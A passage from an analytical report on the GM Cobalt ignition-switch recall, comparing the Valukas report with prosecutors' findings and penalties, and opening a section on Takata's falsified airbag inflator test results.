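In May a quality manager opened a second inquiry, citing a customer whose ignition had turned off while they were driving and noting that GM was having to buy back Cobalts. This time the engineers agreed to replace the slot in the key head with a hole, a change that would have greatly reduced the shut-offs and cost less than a dollar a car. They then cancelled it. GM sold about 618,000 Cobalts and related Pontiacs from the 2005 to 2007 model years in the United States, so new keys for all of them would have cost less than $620,000. In 2014 GM estimated the cost of recalling a slightly larger group, which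 included cars in Canada and Mexico, at $41.3 million.

By June 2005 journalists had noticed the problem. One wrote that a test Cobalt had stalled when his wife's knee apparently hit the steering column. After that report, two GM safety executives drove a Cobalt and confirmed that a knee could switch it off. GM then issued a statement that the car was "still controllable" after a stall, and recommended lighter key rings. Jensen (2005), in *Salamis, key rings and GM's ongoing sense of humor*, mocked the idea that accidentally switching off an engine was not a safety issue. He also reported that GM said it had no consumer complaints, although its own quality manager had cited one in May.

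GM's product investigators, who were responsible for cars already on the road, opened an inquiry on 23 June 2005 and closed it on 28 June. A month later, 16-year-old Amber Marie Rose died in Maryland when her 2005 Cobalt crashed and its airbags did not fire. The car had recorded that its ignition was in the accessory position.

For the airbags, the 2005 decisions are a clear case of an unrecognised hazard. The stalling is harder to excuse, because everyone involved knew that the car could lose power at speed, and courts treat loss of control as a safety matter. The Center for Auto Safety (2014) complained to Valukas that he had left out documents showing that GM's top management considered stalling a safety defect. If so, the engineers applied a more lenient standard than their own company's.

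### The missing word in the dealer bulletin

In February 2005 GM sent dealers a preliminary notice that low torque in the Cobalt's ignition could cause "Engine Stalls". GM advised dealers to tell customers to take unnecessary items off their key rings. In December GM replaced the notice with a formal service bulletin covering more models. Dealers could now give customers who complained a small plastic insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole.

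The bulletin did not contain the word "stall", so a dealer who searched for that word would not find it. The senior manager of product investigations had ordered the word left out, although he knew customers would naturally describe the problem as stalling. He wanted to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention, since it would receive a copy. GM staff had been trying to persuade the agency that stalling was not necessarily a safety defect. NHTSA had agreed in principle, but the staff knew it remained sensitive about the subject.

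The manager chose the bulletin's wording to keep the regulator from noticing a fault that it might have judged differently, much as Toyota's staff later described a redesigned pedal as a "minor" change. This does not quite fit any of the four kinds of failure, because nothing in the bulletin was false and the manager did not know about the airbags, so he was not delaying disclosure of a danger he recognised.

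GM admitted that only about 430 customers received the insert between 2005 and 2014. It had earlier told NHTSA in a letter that the number was 474. By either count, far fewer than one owner in a thousand received the insert.

### Two switches under one part number

DeGiorgio had received many complaints about the switch from colleagues. On 26 April 2006 he signed a document approving a longer plunger and a new spring, which increased the torque considerably. Delphi began supplying the improved switch late that year. According to Delphi's figures, most of the redesigned switches measured 15 N-cm or less, which meant that many still fell short of the specification or barely met it.

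DeGiorgio kept the old part number, against GM's normal practice. Factories, dealers and investigators rely on part numbers to check whether two parts are the same, so nobody could tell a good switch from a bad one without taking it apart.

GM's investigators later compared model years and found that Cobalts from 2005 to 2007 had crashed without their airbags firing, while those from 2008 onwards had not. A change to the switch would have explained the difference, but the parts records indicated no change. The investigators therefore looked for another cause, such as the new anti-theft system on the 2008 models. Their two formal problem-solving studies ended in November 2012 and January 2013 without an answer.

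Yet GM's own files held two pieces of evidence that the investigators did not find when they reviewed the records in 2012. In May 2006 someone attached a supplier's document to a report on Ions that would not start. The document listed a new plunger to bring the torque "within spec". In March 2007 an engineer working on another Ion problem noted that DeGiorgio had increased the torque.

Keeping the same part number had nearly the same effect as falsifying GM's parts records, because it made them wrong on the crucial point of whether the switch had changed. But the sign-off on the redesign was accurate and stayed on file, which one would not expect from someone trying to hide the change. The account GM admitted to gives no motive for keeping the number. The redesign did not fix the switches in cars already on the road.

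### Outsiders make the connection

In October 2006 a 2005 Cobalt ran off a road in Wisconsin, hit the edge of a driveway, flew about 18 metres and struck a clump of trees. Two teenage passengers died. NHTSA sent a team from Indiana University, which inspected the car and the scene. The sheriff's office gave the team the data from the car's event recorder.

The recorder showed the car travelling at 71 mph until three seconds before the crash sensors activated, then a speed of zero. It also showed the ignition in Accessory, where a deputy had found the switch jammed. The investigators then located GM's bulletin about keys that turned too easily. In its *On-Site Air Bag Non-Deployment Investigation* (2007), the Indiana University Transportation Research Center suggested that a knee could have knocked the key as the car left the ground, cutting power to the airbags. Alternatively, the tree may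 have given way too gently to trigger them. A police officer had reached the first of these conclusions in February 2007, two months before the university submitted its report.

NHTSA therefore had the explanation in a report it had paid for. The House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations' *Document Binder Index* (2014) records that NHTSA staff had also selected deaths from GM's early warning reports for the quarters of the Maryland and Wisconsin crashes and asked the company for details. The agency considered the Cobalt's airbags in 2007 and again in 2010, and saw no trend that pointed to a defect. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) blamed the agency for missing several chances to identify the problem.

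In the spring of 2007, NHTSA's questions led a GM airbag engineer, who worked mainly with the company's lawyers, to start tracking Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had not deployed. Recorder data from nine of the crashes showed the ignition in Run in five and in Accessory in four, which did not point clearly to the switch. In May, GM's product investigators put the subject on the agenda of their first review stage but did nothing further.

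In May 2009 the supplier of the airbag module examined the recorder from another fatal Cobalt crash. At a meeting attended by a product investigator and a company lawyer, the supplier told GM that the power might have been off. Nobody at GM had yet traced the hazard to the switch, although its staff had by then been given the explanation more than once.

GM finally changed the slot in the key to a hole for the 2010 model year. One of the engineers involved joked that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea".

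### The investigation that began in 2011

GM's lawyers were the first to press for action. They were defending claims over several crashes, including one that killed a 25-year-old nursing student in Tennessee in December 2009. A GM engineer told them that her airbags had failed because the car's ignition was off. The lawyers worried that the product investigators were not paying enough attention, so they arranged a meeting with them on 27 July 2011. At the meeting, the airbag engineer showed photographs of three of the worst crashes.

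GM assigned the case to an investigator, whom Insurance Journal (2014) identifies as Brian Stouffer. He had made little progress by March 2012, when the lawyers called another meeting. Two weeks later a group of engineers went to a salvage yard to look for an electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales used to weigh fish, and measured the force needed to turn the key in that car and others.

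That evening, an electrical engineer in the group found the old complaints and the 2005 bulletin, and the next day he told his boss that the switch was probably the cause. The same work, or very little more, would have been enough to reach this conclusion in 2005. The engineer's boss immediately told the senior manager of product investigations and a company lawyer who advised on recalls. On 22 May the engineers returned to a salvage yard with proper instruments and tested 44 cars. Most of those from 2003 to 2007 fell below the specification.

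Stouffer asked DeGiorgio whether any change to the switch could explain why later cars did better. DeGiorgio said there had been none that mattered.

From this point, GM's failure was in delaying disclosure. Its director of safety and others who decided what entered the recall process knew that the switch could disable the airbags and that people had died. They met at long intervals for more than a year without starting that process. They wanted an attractive and affordable repair, enough spare parts, and a complete explanation of the difference between the older and newer cars, although the law required none of these before GM notified NHTSA.

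The three vice presidents who formally decided on recalls did not consider the switch until December 2013, so the case is also partly one of employees not telling senior executives what they knew. But another vice president had chaired a meeting in May 2012 where the electrical engineer explained the cause. The vice president encouraged the group to test the explanation with more scientific study, and the salvage-yard tests confirmed it a week later.

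### The Melton lawsuit

Brooke Melton, 29, died in Georgia in March 2010 after her 2005 Cobalt crashed. The car's recorder showed that the ignition was in the Accessory position. Her family argued that she had lost control because the power steering had failed. Their case did not concern the airbags.

Nine days before she died, GM had recalled Cobalts for an unrelated power steering fault and acknowledged that losing power steering was by itself a safety defect. A slipping ignition key also cut the power steering, along with other systems. GM admits to missing the five-day deadline by about 20 months, counting from the spring of 2012. By GM's own reasoning in the power steering recall, the count could start in March 2010.

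The family's lawyer found the 2005 bulletin and asked GM whether it had ever changed the switch. GM denied any change that would affect the torque. The family's experts, McSwain Engineering, took switches apart, which GM's investigators had not done, and reported the results in *General Motors Ignition Switch* (2014). The plunger from a 2005 Cobalt was 10.6 millimetres long, and the one in a new replacement part was 12.2. Turning the old switch out of Run took 9.24 N-cm of torque, and turning the new one took 17.57. Photographs of switches from successive years showed the plunger standing higher in a car built in March 2007 than in one built in August 2006, which roughly dated the change.

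On 29 April 2013 the lawyer questioned DeGiorgio under oath and showed him X-rays of the two plungers. DeGiorgio again denied knowing of any change. The next day he took apart two switches himself and saw the difference. He has said that he told his boss and another supervisor, and that they advised him to leave it to the legal department.

For a year, GM's investigators had missed a difference of 1.6 millimetres. It gave them the explanation they needed, but the company hired its own outside expert to check it, and Stouffer understood that he was to wait for the result. In June, while the expert was working, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec when his 2007 Cobalt hit some trees. The ignition was in the accessory position and the driver's airbag did not deploy.

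By July GM's expert had confirmed the findings of the Meltons' expert. GM's outside lawyers advised the company to settle, warning that a jury would almost certainly find the switch defective, and GM paid the family $5 million. GM began its formal recall process only after Delphi sent it the records of the 2006 redesign in late October.

### The recalls of February and March 2014

GM's recall committee considered the Cobalt on 17 December 2013. Its members had slides on 23 reports of airbags failing to fire, five of them in fatal crashes. The slides compared the case with trucks that GM had recalled in 2002 because a sensor fault could stop their airbags from firing. That recall was based on nine reports, including one of a death. The Cobalts as a whole had fewer reports per vehicle than the trucks, but the 2005 Cobalt had more. The committee asked for more study.

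GM agreed to a recall on 31 January 2014 and notified NHTSA on 7 February. The recall covered the 2005 to 2007 Cobalt and the related Pontiac G5 but left out the Ion, which had used the same switch for longer.

There were no confirmed cases in the Ion because GM had failed to find them, though the committee's slides listed the shape of the steering column and the type of customer as possible reasons. Unlike the Cobalt's recorder, the Ion's could not store data once the power was off, so a crash caused by the switch left no record of the key's position. Stouffer had also missed the reports of deaths in 2004 Ions. After press criticism, GM looked again and found four deaths. On 25 February it announced a recall of another 748,024 cars in the United States, including every Ion.

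On 28 March GM extended the recall to later model years, bringing the total to 2.6 million cars. The later cars had left the factory with the improved switch, but mechanics might since have replaced it with an old one, because both had the same part number. GM could not tell which cars had received old switches.

### Why the death toll is 13, 15 or 124

In early 2014 GM linked the defect to 13 deaths in 31 frontal crashes, a count cited in *GM Warranty Claims for Ignition Switch Defects on Recalled Vehicles* (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democratic Staff, 2014). By September 2015 GM acknowledged 15 deaths. Both figures cover only frontal crashes in which the airbags did not fire and the switch may have been the reason. They exclude Brooke Melton's death because nobody alleged that her front airbag should have fired.

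The figure of 124 comes from a compensation fund that GM set up under the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, which accepted claims for that many deaths. Automotive Fleet described the switches as "tied to" 124 deaths. The fund was open to families of people GM's count left out, such as back-seat passengers, pedestrians and occupants of other cars. Valukas told the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014) that he had not tried to determine which crashes the switch had caused, and that this was for the courts or Feinberg to decide.

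None of the three figures is a measured total. GM's figure covers a narrow set of crashes, but including a crash did not require proof that the switch was to blame. In the Wisconsin crash, for example, the Indiana investigators did not settle whether the airbags failed to deploy because of the switch or because the tree gave way, and none of the three people in the car was wearing a seat belt. The fund's figure depends on which families applied and on what evidence survived from crashes that were, in some cases, ten years old.

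## Cover-up or incompetence: the Valukas report against the prosecutors' account

In June 2014 Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to explain its ten-year delay in issuing a recall, reported that he had found no cover-up. In September 2015 GM admitted to federal prosecutors that it had concealed the defect from NHTSA for almost two years. The two accounts rely on much of the same evidence, because GM gave the prosecutors the facts Valukas's team had gathered. They differ over the last two years before the recall, and over how deliberate a delay must be to count as a cover-up.

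### What Valukas could see

Valukas described his methods under oath on 18 June 2014, at a hearing recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). In roughly 70 days, his team questioned more than 230 people in about 350 interviews, a few of which lasted six to eight hours. It also collected 41 million documents, including the contents of top executives' hard drives, and checked employees' statements against them.

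Valukas had much less evidence from people outside GM. Delphi did not let him interview its staff and gave him only some of its documents. He wrote to the main lawyers for crash victims, including those in the case that had exposed the two different switches, but none of them replied. His evidence therefore includes little from the people with the most reason to contradict GM.

Valukas told the Senate that he had found individual errors, poor management, "byzantine committee structures" and no sense of urgency. At the House hearing he said he had no evidence that anyone at GM had deliberately withheld information about the Cobalt that they considered a safety matter. He also confirmed that GM's top leaders, including its general counsel, Michael Millikin, had gone years without knowing of the problem. Mary Barra, who became chief executive in January 2014, testified that she learned in December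 2013 that colleagues were studying an issue with the Cobalt, and on 31 January that it concerned the ignition switch.

This clears only a small group at the very top. A vice president had chaired a meeting on the switch in May 2012. Jim Federico, a senior executive who worked on the airbag problem that year, reported directly to Barra for part of the time, though she said he never told her about it. The 15 employees GM dismissed over the affair included a vice president for regulatory affairs, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Representative Diana DeGette called the leaders' ignorance "alarming" and said it did not absolve them. GM's directors also seem to have wanted a second opinion. *GM board launches formal probe after recall debacle* (Huddleston, 2014) relayed press reports that they had hired another law firm to find out why warnings had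 not reached them.

Valukas also had ties to GM. He chaired Jenner & Block, which already worked for GM, and prosecutors addressed their 2015 agreement with the company to him and two colleagues as GM's attorneys. The Center for Auto Safety had written to him the previous June that his report amounted to "a corporate defense against criminal charges". That is too harsh, because the report embarrassed GM on nearly every page. But "no cover-up" was the finding a defence lawyer would most have wanted, and it came from the firm that later negotiated the settlement.

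### Words to avoid and the "GM nod"

Valukas blamed much of the delay on GM's habits, including how its staff wrote. The best evidence for this is a January 2008 training presentation, which NHTSA attached to the *Consent Order*, its May 2014 settlement with GM. One slide lists more than 60 "judgment words" that engineers should keep out of reports. Some are absurd, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", and two refer to GM's own past, "Corvair-like" and "brakes like an 'X' car". But the list also includes ordinary words such as "dangerous", "failure", "problem", "safety" and "defect". Engineers were to write "has potential safety implications" instead of "safety", and "does not perform to design" instead of "defect".

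This advice has some merit. "Broke and separated 10mm" is more informative to a colleague than "failed", and in the slides GM also told staff to make sure that any risk they identified was dealt with. GM's lawyers knew how a jury might read a colourful email. But the legal duty to report depends on the words "safety" and "defect", and an engineer who avoids both will find it hard to tell a recall committee that it has a duty to act.

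The same slides give "Accelerator Pedal Potential Restriction" as an example of the approved style. The phrase describes a floor mat that could stop the accelerator from returning to idle. GM redesigned the mat for new vehicles of two 2007 models but took no action on those it had already sold. Toyota had recalled mats for this hazard four months earlier.

The presentation came too late to explain the Cobalt decisions of 2005. But a manager ordered the word "stall" removed from a dealer bulletin that year, so the habit of avoiding such words was probably older than the slides.

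Valukas also reported that some employees took no notes at safety meetings. Barra described to him the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described the "GM salute", arms crossed and fingers pointing at other people. NAFUSA quotes Valukas's complaint that the switch went through "an astonishing number of committees" and he could not identify a decision-maker. Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence* quotes the report's line "Although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility." Insurance Journal noted that a safety team had tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot.

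Blaming a company's culture is convenient because no individual has to answer for it. At the hearing, Barra preferred to talk about "specific people". Tim Murphy, the subcommittee's chairman, pointed out that GM had dismissed 15 people out of some 210,000. When DeGette asked, Valukas said those 15 were not the only ones who had practised the nod and the salute.

### Employees who did call it a safety problem

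Murphy found it hard to believe that not one of those 210,000 employees had said that GM was making a mistake. At least one had, about a very similar fault. In October 2005 an employee was driving a 2006 Chevrolet Impala home from work when she hit a pothole at 45 mph. The ignition slipped out of Run, the car stalled, and the driver behind had to swerve around her. "I think this is a serious safety problem," she wrote to colleagues, adding, "I am thinking big recall." She suggested a switch with a stronger detent, which the Cobalt also needed. GM recalled the Impala on 16 June 2014, two days before the hearing. Barra said she knew of no deaths from the fault in the cars recalled that day.

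Valukas told the House that GM's staff had regarded the Cobalt's switch as a matter of convenience until about 2009. The Impala email shows that an employee could recognise the danger of stalling in 2005 without knowing anything about airbags. It does not refute his account, since it concerned another car and reached other people.

Courtland Kelley's case suggests why others might have kept quiet. Kelley worked on the Chevrolet Cavalier, the Cobalt's predecessor, and complained about a defective fuel line. Murphy, citing a *Bloomberg Businessweek* article, said Kelley had to keep raising the problem and even threatened to become a whistleblower. Representative Jan Schakowsky said he had apparently lost his job as a result. His successor, Oakley, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety issues because he believed GM had forced Kelley out for doing so.

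Murphy took this to mean that Oakley had withheld safety information, which goes further than the evidence. Someone can report a fault and then not argue when colleagues dismiss it. Oakley's belief about Kelley may also have been wrong, but it still affected how he behaved, and it explains silence better than a general lack of urgency does. Barra said that Oakley still worked for GM and had since raised safety concerns, which the company was investigating.

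### What the lawyers knew

GM's in-house lawyers had pressed the product investigators to act in 2011. Valukas told the Senate that by that year, outside counsel had warned the lawyers that GM might have to pay punitive damages for leaving the problem alone for so long. An experienced lawyer had read the file and thought a jury might decide that GM's conduct deserved punishment. But the in-house lawyers treated the warning as a litigation matter, and their superior, Millikin, remained unaware of the defect.

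GM admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice that, at a lawyers' meeting about a Virginia crash in late July 2012, a newly hired attorney asked why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. The others replied that the engineers were looking into it but had not yet found a solution. The new attorney concluded that the legal department had done all it could. The same month, a GM lawyer sent the manager of product investigations the 2007 Indiana University study, which had suggested that the switch disabled the airbags. The lawyer had received the study because the Virginia plaintiffs' expert had cited it.

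The senior attorney who advised engineers on recalls was involved almost throughout. This attorney approved GM's June 2005 press statement about the Cobalt, heard in spring 2012 that the switch was the likely cause of the airbag failures, and asked a vice president that May to move the matter along. GM still did not correct its 2005 assurance that the stalling was not a safety concern. In July 2013 outside counsel warned that a plaintiff could compellingly argue that GM "essentially has done nothing to correct the problem for the last nine years". GM settled that case, and it notified NHTSA seven months after the warning.

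Valukas searched the legal department's emails for signs that lawyers had settled cases to hide the defect and prevent a recall. He found none, and GM's outside lawyers told him of none. Murphy objected that the plaintiffs' lawyers, who might have known what GM withheld from them, had never answered. On the available evidence, GM's in-house lawyers seem more likely to have thought that telling the engineers was enough than to have conspired to hide the defect. The 15 people GM dismissed included a senior lawyer in charge of product liability cases.

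### What GM admitted in 2015

The prosecutors charged GM with a scheme to conceal material facts from a regulator and with wire fraud. Both charges covered the period from the spring of 2012, when staff traced the airbag failures to the switch, to the recall in February 2014. GM admitted that during this time some of its staff took active steps to keep the matter "offline", outside the formal recall process, until the company could "package, present, explain" and handle it.

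On 22 October 2012, GM's safety director and others met NHTSA officials in Washington and described a methodical process in which a suspected safety problem moved promptly from the investigators to the recall committees. The GM group had known about the switch for five months and had not put it into the first stage of that process.

At a meeting on 7 November 2013, GM presented slides to the agency showing that in 2012 a safety issue waited an average of 33 days to enter the process and another 13 days for a decision. The Cobalt had entered the process two days before the meeting, after about 804 days of formal investigation, and the decision took another 87 days. GM also suggested that it would quickly recall cars with any airbag defect that gave the driver no warning.

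GM did not admit to inventing any of these figures, and the averages may well have been right. They were misleading because the people presenting them did not mention the most important case. In the terms used for the other carmakers, GM delayed disclosure and gave a misleading account of the process, but this fell short of falsification.

The fraud charge concerned used cars. Until about May 2013, dealers sold some 800 cars with the defective switch under a GM programme certifying that the ignition system and keys had been checked. The admitted facts do not show that whoever ran this programme knew about the switch. The prosecutors combined a false assurance from one part of the company with knowledge of the defect in another, which they could do because they were charging the company and not a person.

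### Where the accounts conflict

The two accounts differ little on the years before 2012. The prosecutors alleged no criminal scheme for that period, and they accepted that the engineers who considered the switch in 2004 and 2005 were not thinking about the airbags.

The two accounts do conflict from the spring of 2012 onward. When Murphy asked Valukas what would count as a cover-up, he answered that it would be one if an individual understood that information concerned safety and decided to conceal it. GM later admitted that its safety director and others knew of a deadly defect and kept it out of the process through which NHTSA would have learned of it, which comes very close to Valukas's definition.

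Valukas's defenders could reply that these people meant to disclose the defect eventually. By December 2013 everyone involved understood that a recall was inevitable. The manager who ran the recall process argued against deciding that month because GM would have to announce a danger it could not yet repair. Owners could have reduced the risk while they waited by taking everything except the car key off their key rings, though the manager's reason sounds humane. The safety director and the senior recall lawyer were by then openly worried about how the "timeline" would look to NHTSA.

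The company's rules also made it harder to tell who was concealing anything. No employee, not even the safety director, had authority to report a defect to NHTSA until a committee of three vice presidents decided that one existed. Employees below the committee could therefore truthfully say that disclosure was not up to them. But the same people decided when the committee would hear about the switch, and they did not put it on the agenda for about a year and a half.

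GM's admissions deserve more weight than Valukas's finding for these two years, because the company made them against its own interest and promised never to contradict them. They still need some caution, because both sides negotiated the wording and the prosecutors needed a scheme to conceal in order to charge a crime. Congress has set no criminal penalty for simply failing to report a defect. The long gaps between the meetings in 2012 and 2013 suggest neglect as much as calculation, and there was probably some of each.

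### Whether cost came before safety

Barra said that Valukas had found no evidence that any employee had traded off safety against cost, according to *GM Receives ‘Brutally Tough’ and ‘Deeply Troubling’ Report* in DBusiness. Christy Goldsmith Romero, the inspector general for the fund that had bailed GM out, claimed nearly the opposite. In *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, she said that GM could have greatly reduced the risk by changing the key for less than a dollar a car but "chose not to because of the cost".

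GM rejected the new key in 2005, when the engineers thought they were dealing with a nuisance. According to Valukas, they argued over whether each remedy was worth the money because they did not realise they were dealing with a safety defect. His explanation is convincing for the airbags, and it is a fair answer to Goldsmith Romero, who described the decision as though GM already knew the defect was deadly.

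Barra's statement that employees made no trade-off between safety and cost fits the stalling less well. One manager had wanted the stalling fixed whatever the cost, but his colleagues did not think it dangerous and rejected the remedies partly because of their price. The statement is true of those colleagues only if making a trade-off requires accepting that safety is at stake. Valukas seems to have seen the risk in this, because he recommended that GM never again close a safety inquiry for lack of an "acceptable business case".

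Neither Barra nor Goldsmith Romero mentioned the later period, when a concern with cost is harder to excuse. In 2012 and 2013, GM's staff knew about the airbags but waited for an affordable remedy, among other things. Still, nobody has shown that they turned down a repair because of its price.

### The reports GM had already sent to NHTSA

The Center for Auto Safety's main objection was that Valukas had ignored GM's own early warning reports. Its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* counted 2,004 claims of death or injury that GM had reported to NHTSA on the recalled models by the end of 2013. Many of these claims may have had nothing to do with the switch. But the Center argued that they had revealed deaths from it as early as 2004, and that date fits what GM later admitted. Two people died in Saturn Ions in July and November of that year when the airbags did not fire. GM's investigator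 missed deaths in Ions of that model year when he prepared the first recall, so ignoring the reports left a serious gap in an inquiry into why the recall took so long.

The Center also wrote that Valukas interviewed nobody about the 2001 choice of a switch with a short plunger. That can't be quite right, because he interviewed Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer in charge of the switch. Its complaint about stalling is stronger, because carmakers had issued more than 300 recalls for stalling, and GM itself had fought and lost a court case over loss of power on the road. GM as a company had every reason to know that stalling could be a safety defect, whatever its Cobalt engineers believed.

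The early warning reports count against NHTSA as well, since the agency received them. In the spring of 2007 its staff told GM they were concerned about the high number of complaints that airbags in Cobalts and Ions had not deployed, and they asked about the girl's death in Maryland. By then NHTSA also had the Indiana study, yet it opened no formal investigation. GM's misleading presentations do not excuse this, because they came five years later.

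By 2013 NHTSA understood GM's habits, though it did not know about the switch. On 23 July its director of defects investigation complained in an email to GM's safety director that the company was "slow to communicate" and "slow to act", including on other airbag defects. According to the safety director's notes of their meeting two days later, NHTSA agreed that GM seemed to have a "robust and rigorous process" but worried that it was used mainly to prove that an issue was not a safety defect. GM had been handling stalling this way since 2005.

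The prosecutors had little reason to dwell on any of this, because their case treated NHTSA as the party GM had deceived, and the agency had helped with the investigation. Valukas was asked to investigate GM. That left the House committee to examine the regulator. Senators concentrated on the company. The senator who opened a July 2014 hearing praised Barra and blamed "outrageously incompetent management".

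### The penalties

In the consent order GM admitted that it had broken the five-day rule and agreed to pay $35 million, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. Without that cap, the penalty of up to $7,000 per vehicle could have reached more than $15 billion for the 2.19 million recalled cars. GM paid about $16 a car. Schakowsky called the penalty "a slap on the wrist" for a company with revenue of over $150 billion.

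The order's most useful term bars GM from putting off a meeting to decide on a recall because it has not found the precise cause of a defect or prepared a remedy. GM had relied on this excuse since 2012. Most of the order expired after three years, but this term has no end date, and neither does GM's promise to train its staff to talk openly about defects and to disavow parts of the 2008 presentation.

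The deferred prosecution agreement cost GM $900 million. Prosecutors credited GM for dismissing wrongdoers, compensating victims and supplying "unvarnished facts" from its internal investigation. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. General Motors Company*, they approved Bart Schwartz, a former prosecutor, as independent monitor in October 2015. He was to review how GM corrected earlier safety statements, whether it followed its own recall process, how it handled known defects in certified used cars, and whether engineering evidence from lawsuits reached the people who decide on recalls.

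That last task directly addressed what had gone wrong with the Cobalt. But Schwartz had a right to see only documents that were not legally privileged. For privileged documents, which usually include communications between a company and its lawyers, GM promised its "best efforts". Like Toyota's monitor, he could not judge whether the company's decisions about defects were correct.

Prosecutors charged no individual at GM, although the agreement protected only the company and its subsidiaries. The duty to report belonged to GM, and no employee could fulfill it alone. To convict the safety director, for example, prosecutors would have had to prove that the director personally meant to deceive NHTSA. That would have been difficult at a company where Valukas had spent 70 days looking for a decision-maker.

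## Takata airbag inflators: falsified tests from 2000 and their consequences to today

In 2017 Takata, a Tokyo company that was one of the three largest airbag makers, admitted giving carmakers false test results for about 15 years. Its staff made up data, which nobody has shown GM's staff did, and some of its senior executives knew. It is less clear how much the false results contributed to the later deaths, because most of the airbags that killed people seem to have burst after years of heat and humidity, and a test on a new part might not have revealed that danger.

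### Why the inflators burst

An airbag's inflator is a steel canister that holds tablets or wafers of solid propellant. In a crash, an igniter lights the propellant, and the resulting gas fills the cushion in a few hundredths of a second. Takata's earlier propellant was based on the compound tetrazole. In the late 1990s the company began developing inflators whose propellant was mainly ammonium nitrate, which is better known as a fertiliser and an ingredient of mining explosives.

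According to *Danger Behind the Wheel* (2015), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's minority staff, the change let Takata build smaller, cheaper inflators. They also gave off less toxic fumes, which could spare people chemical burns and breathing problems. Takata must have made the switch before 2001, the date given in press reports the staff cite, because some of the inflators that later burst were made in the autumn of 2000.

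Pure ammonium nitrate changes its crystal structure at about 32 degrees Celsius, a temperature that a parked car can pass twice a day in summer. Its volume also changes, which can crack a propellant tablet. Takata used a "phase-stabilized" version, with an additive that suppresses this change. But ammonium nitrate also absorbs water, and over several years in a humid climate, moisture can get into an inflator, especially through a poor seal. Fraunhofer ICT, a German research institute that studied the inflators, found that the moisture may slowly make the propellant more porous.

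A solid propellant burns at its surface, so a dense tablet burns from the outside inwards at a predictable rate. In a porous tablet, hot gas enters the pores and much more of the propellant burns at once. Gas then builds up faster than it can escape through the vents of the steel canister. The rising pressure makes the propellant burn faster still, which raises the pressure further until the canister bursts and fragments fly through the cushion at the person behind it. This can happen even in a minor crash, and it can kill a driver who might have walked away if the car had no airbag.

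In November 2015 NHTSA complained that Takata had studied the inflator problem for at least eight years without finding a definitive root cause. The following February, according to NPR (2016), rocket specialists hired by ten carmakers blamed a combination of humidity, the inflators' design, manufacturing problems and the ammonium nitrate. Takata put a desiccant, or drying agent, in some of its inflators, but those without it have caused nearly all the deaths and injuries.

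### The guilty plea

The Justice Department's *Takata Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $1 Billion* sets out Takata's admissions. From about 2000, the company knew that some of its ammonium nitrate inflators did not meet carmakers' specifications and that some had ruptured in tests. It persuaded carmakers to buy the inflators by giving them reports that made the test results look better than they were and, in some cases, left out the ruptures. Employees, including key executives, routinely discussed the falsification in emails and in conversation. Executives kept withholding the true results after inflators began injuring and killing people. Senior executives had known of the fraud for years, but Takata disciplined nobody for it until 2015.

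Takata's staff falsified the measurements, whereas Mitsubishi's staff had hidden genuine complaints and Toyota's had given NHTSA false dates.

Prosecutors said that Takata put profits and production schedules ahead of safety. Former employees described the pressure in press interviews collected by Senate Commerce Committee staff. Carmakers had adopted "just-in-time" production, in which parts arrive only as the assembly line needs them. Takata's workers heard that a late shipment could cost the company tens of thousands of dollars for every minute a carmaker's line stood still. A former manager at its Texas distribution centre recalled being told "Just ship it" after objecting to questionable airbags.

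### Engineers who objected

Senate staff published internal documents in February 2016, a year before the plea. Several concern validation reports, in which a supplier shows a carmaker that a design works and that the factory can build it consistently.

In August 2004 an engineering manager at Takata's plant in Armada, Michigan, complained about colleagues who received inflator data so that they could "selectively modify" it. The manager warned that the figures Takata gave its Asian customers would always be suspect when compared with those on file in Michigan, and asked, "How do we make this stop?" Takata told the Senate Commerce Committee staff that it could not substantiate the allegation and had found no evidence that anyone manipulated data on the inflator involved.

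On 6 January 2005, Bob Schubert, an airbag production engineer, sent a memo about the PSDI-5 inflator to Al Bernat, the vice president in charge of both engineering and quality assurance. Schubert listed eight changes to the original validation reports. Some turned a failing result into a passing one, and others removed test data. He called the version that went to the customer "a clear misrepresentation of the facts".

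Schubert also found that colleagues had changed or deleted, without giving a reason, results that already met the specification. They had no need to alter these to get bad parts past the customer. Some of the people who prepared the reports seem to have stopped thinking of them as records of what had happened in a test.

Bernat ran both departments, so he was responsible for checking quality and for the engineers whose reports were in doubt. Former employees later alleged in the New York Times that he had ordered the destruction of airbag parts that failed tests in 2000 and 2004.

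Employees were still complaining in October 2006, when an engineering manager wrote to another manager and several directors about "wonderful fictitious PV reports" (process validation reports) and said the factory should have protested long before. Earlier in the same exchange, a quality manager in Mexico had warned that a customer who audited the plant's records would find many failures, with rates as high as 38% in some weeks. Takata dismissed these emails as overblown and not based on first-hand knowledge. That may be true of the engineering manager's email, but the quality manager was describing the plant's own records.

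By 2010 Takata's inflators had killed two drivers and Honda had begun recalling cars, but Takata was still falsifying test results. That year its engineers prepared slides on an experimental inflator, the SDI-X 1.7, which had poor welds and a casing whose strength varied widely in tests. One slide, headed "Reporting Fidelity", compared the real figures with those Honda had received, which omitted some values and included invented ones. The engineers wrote that Takata's Japanese office had known the results "but altered them and reported good results to Honda", which now wanted to use the design. Takata replied that the inflator never went into production.

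The last of the objectors was a director in Takata's inflator and propellant organisation. In March 2013 the company asked him to explain to a carmaker which inflators a new recall would cover. He thought one of the recall's limits was "technically unsupportable" and another rested on a false account of the production records. In his notes he warned that the recall would either include good inflators or miss suspect ones, and called this a possible violation of "our moral obligation to protect the public".

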